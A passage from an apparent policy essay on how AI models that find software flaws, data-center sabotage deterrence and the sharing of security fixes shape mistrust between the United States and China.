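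Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior official to comment. In September he named Mythos and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find flaws and write malicious software. He said that some countries could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

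Chen runs an intelligence service, so he had a stake in the subject, and he did not mention China's own offensive operations. But his description of the models' abilities was mainstream. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that such models could reshape cyber attack and defense within months.

These complaints differ from the American argument about Soviet shelters because Chinese officials were worried about a tool that can attack directly, while American analysts had to infer a possible attack from a protective program. None of the Chinese officials accused the United States of repairing its networks in order to start a war. The closest parallel is the question of access, because a country that cannot use the best tool for finding flaws will probably take longer to repair its own. Jacob Helberg, the American undersecretary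 of state for economic affairs, said the June restrictions were designed to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). He may well be right about the motive, but the restrictions leave Chinese infrastructure just as exposed either way.

Chinese news sites covered the December warnings calmly. *Anthropic和OpenAI罕见联合声明 共促密码学安全升级* (2026) ("Anthropic and OpenAI issue rare joint statement to promote stronger cryptography") repeated that the findings posed no direct threat to the public, and it did not suggest a hostile purpose. News reports are weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks, but these were not an attempt to stir up alarm.

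### Data centers and the threat of sabotage

Data centers, the buildings where companies train and run AI on specialized chips, raise a problem closer to the one Jervis described. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already deters any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

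Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would want to stop a state from building it, because that state could overwhelm them if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They could recruit insiders, corrupt the training data or attack the cooling system, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data center. A government that expects such attacks has little reason to start the project.

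If the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction is right, peace depends on data centers staying vulnerable, just as mutual assured destruction depended on exposed cities. "Superintelligence Strategy" makes this comparison, citing the ABM Treaty. It recommends formal understandings not to fortify data centers and warns that "rumors alone" of fortification could frighten a rival. A government that buried its largest data center under a mountain could seem to be preparing a bid for dominance, because its main gain would be the ability to finish a project that others wanted to stop.

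They doubt that burying a data center would work. It could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding chips later would be harder still, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Boeing's buried machines only had to survive a blast and be dug out afterward, but a data center also needs power and cooling while it runs.

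The slow construction of buried data centers creates a danger that Soviet shelters did not. If an ordinary center takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. A rival that feared the finished center would have that long to attack it before completion, so hardening could provoke the strike it was meant to prevent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from premises similar to those of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which appeared a few months later. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival might rationally risk a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, hoping that the war would stay limited, though it might not. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of such an attack keeps the peace, but Katzke and Futerman see it as a likely route to war between great powers. They think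 states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed that others were racing, so they want a system for verifying that nobody has started.

Another weakness of the theory is the timing of sabotage. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack everyone could see, but sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, so the attacker must judge from outside how close a project is and what it is for. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be too optimistic, because a company can train its strongest models and serve ordinary customers on the same kinds of chips. Judging a government's aims from the size of a data center would be much like judging them from the number of its shelters.

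Covert sabotage is also an odd basis for deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are unpredictable even without software bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a victim that cannot tell sabotage from a bug may not be deterred, and it may blame a rival for an ordinary failure. The paper proposes that each side make clear in advance which hostile acts it would take and in what order. That would help with missiles and open cyberattacks, but a secret attack works only if the victim does not notice it.

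According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program is enough to spy on most AI companies. If those companies use AI to find and fix such flaws, rivals lose quieter ways of interfering and have to depend more on missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that AI companies protect their models much better against theft by terrorists and small hostile states, but those protections would hinder Chinese or American saboteurs as well. Repairing software could therefore make a standoff based on sabotage more dangerous, even if nothing were built underground.

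### Ordinary reasons to protect an expensive building

Most protection of data centers serves ordinary business needs rather than a bid for dominance. The chips are expensive, thieves want the models, and customers expect the service to survive a storm or a power failure. Any sensible owner would install guards, backup generators, fire suppression and flood barriers, so an observer learns almost nothing about national strategy from them. Remote sites are ambiguous too, because *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends them so that an attack on a data center would not endanger a city.

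Deep burial against missiles is different, because few commercial owners would pay for it. But its value as a warning depends on whether anyone has threatened to attack. Suppose a state seeking dominance would bury its main data center 60 percent of the time, and a cautious state only 6 percent. An observer who began with a 10 percent suspicion of a bid for dominance would raise it to about 53 percent on discovering a buried data center. If rivals had openly said they were prepared to bomb data centers, and cautious states therefore buried theirs 30 percent of the time, the same discovery would raise the suspicion to only about 18 percent. These figures are invented, but in general, the more openly governments threaten sabotage, the more reason cautious states have to harden their data centers, and the weaker hardening becomes as evidence of a bid for dominance.

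Inspecting a rival's AI facilities could help more than guessing what happens inside them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could examine a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether it was creating new destabilizing models, without revealing company secrets, though the paper calls this idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, which might be no easier than trusting each other.

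### Proposals for a more resilient society

Other proposals focus on society as a whole. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that restrictions on AI become less effective as more developers catch up, so societies should also prepare to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses such as election manipulation and cyberterrorism. The framework addresses how a society can reduce the harm it suffers and does not depend on a theory of how rival governments would react.

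In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defense easier relative to attack. He expected a world with strong defenses to be safer and freer. Such a world resembles the safest of Jervis's four worlds, but AI that finds software flaws does not fit there because rivals cannot recognize it as purely defensive.

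The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that governments will focus on keeping strong models away from dangerous people and spend less on upgrading infrastructure and installing patches. It adds that restricted access could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. That concern is mainly about who holds power, but exclusive access could also alarm rivals, because a model that finds software flaws helps a country attack others as well as defend itself, whereas installing patches only makes it harder to attack.

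Of these works, *Superintelligence Strategy* pays the most attention to rivals' perceptions, though mainly in relation to data centers. It recommends spreading technologies that favor defense as widely as possible. According to the paper, attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure because they need only one overlooked flaw. AI might weaken that advantage by finding most of the flaws before attackers do, but only where operators can install the fixes.

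### Disclosure and shared repairs as reassurance

Unlike a Soviet shelter, which could protect only the people who could reach it and whose concrete was visible to American satellites, a software repair can protect people in every country and cannot be detected by satellite. Foreigners could still follow much of the switch to post-quantum cryptography on the open internet, because anyone who connects to a public website can check which encryption it offers. They could not follow it inside military networks or the control systems of power stations, which matter most in a war.

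Network repairs also weaken a rival's deterrent less than a shelter program might, since they, like vaccines, leave cities exposed to nuclear weapons. A rival can usually offset them by installing the same repairs, and they work equally well for a country that suffers a surprise attack. They therefore look defensive by the tests that apply to any protective program. The exception would be a flaw in a rival's nuclear command systems, because a country that could exploit the flaw while protecting itself might hope to prevent retaliation.

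Governments and companies can share three different things, and each carries its own risk:

- A *warning* that a weakness exists tells defenders to hurry, but it also tells attackers that there is something to find.
- A *repair* protects whoever installs it, though a skilled reader can work out the flaw from it and attack those who have not.
- The *model* itself would let a rival repair its own private systems, but would also help it attack.

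Sharing repairs is usually the most reassuring of these measures. Like sharing a vaccine, it gives up an advantage that a state planning an attack would want to keep. It is more convincing if the recipient can inspect the repair, because otherwise a Chinese engineer might reasonably suspect an American one of hiding a backdoor in it.

Offering to repair a rival's software is more awkward. An American company that reported a flaw in the programs that run Chinese power stations would be admitting that it had searched them. Chinese officials might thank the company but wonder which flaws it had kept back, and they would have no way to find out. A government could appear generous by disclosing 1,000 flaws while keeping the ten most useful secret.

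December's warnings also showed the harm done by telling people only part of the story. On December 3, before the companies had described their findings, experts told Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, and Bitcoin fell to a two-year low.

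Full publication would have ended the confusion but could have shown criminals how to attack systems that will take months or years to replace, while saying nothing would have given everyone else no reason to hurry. The companies' compromise was reasonable, though it still requires foreign governments to trust an account they cannot check. The companies quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

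Confirmation from Britain, a close American ally, is more convincing in London and Tokyo than in Beijing. Chinese cryptographers who had seen the evidence could vouch for it more convincingly to their own government. But the United States would have to tell them which algorithms were weak while many American systems still relied on those algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the weak algorithms in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and after that the companies, at least, would risk less by sharing more.
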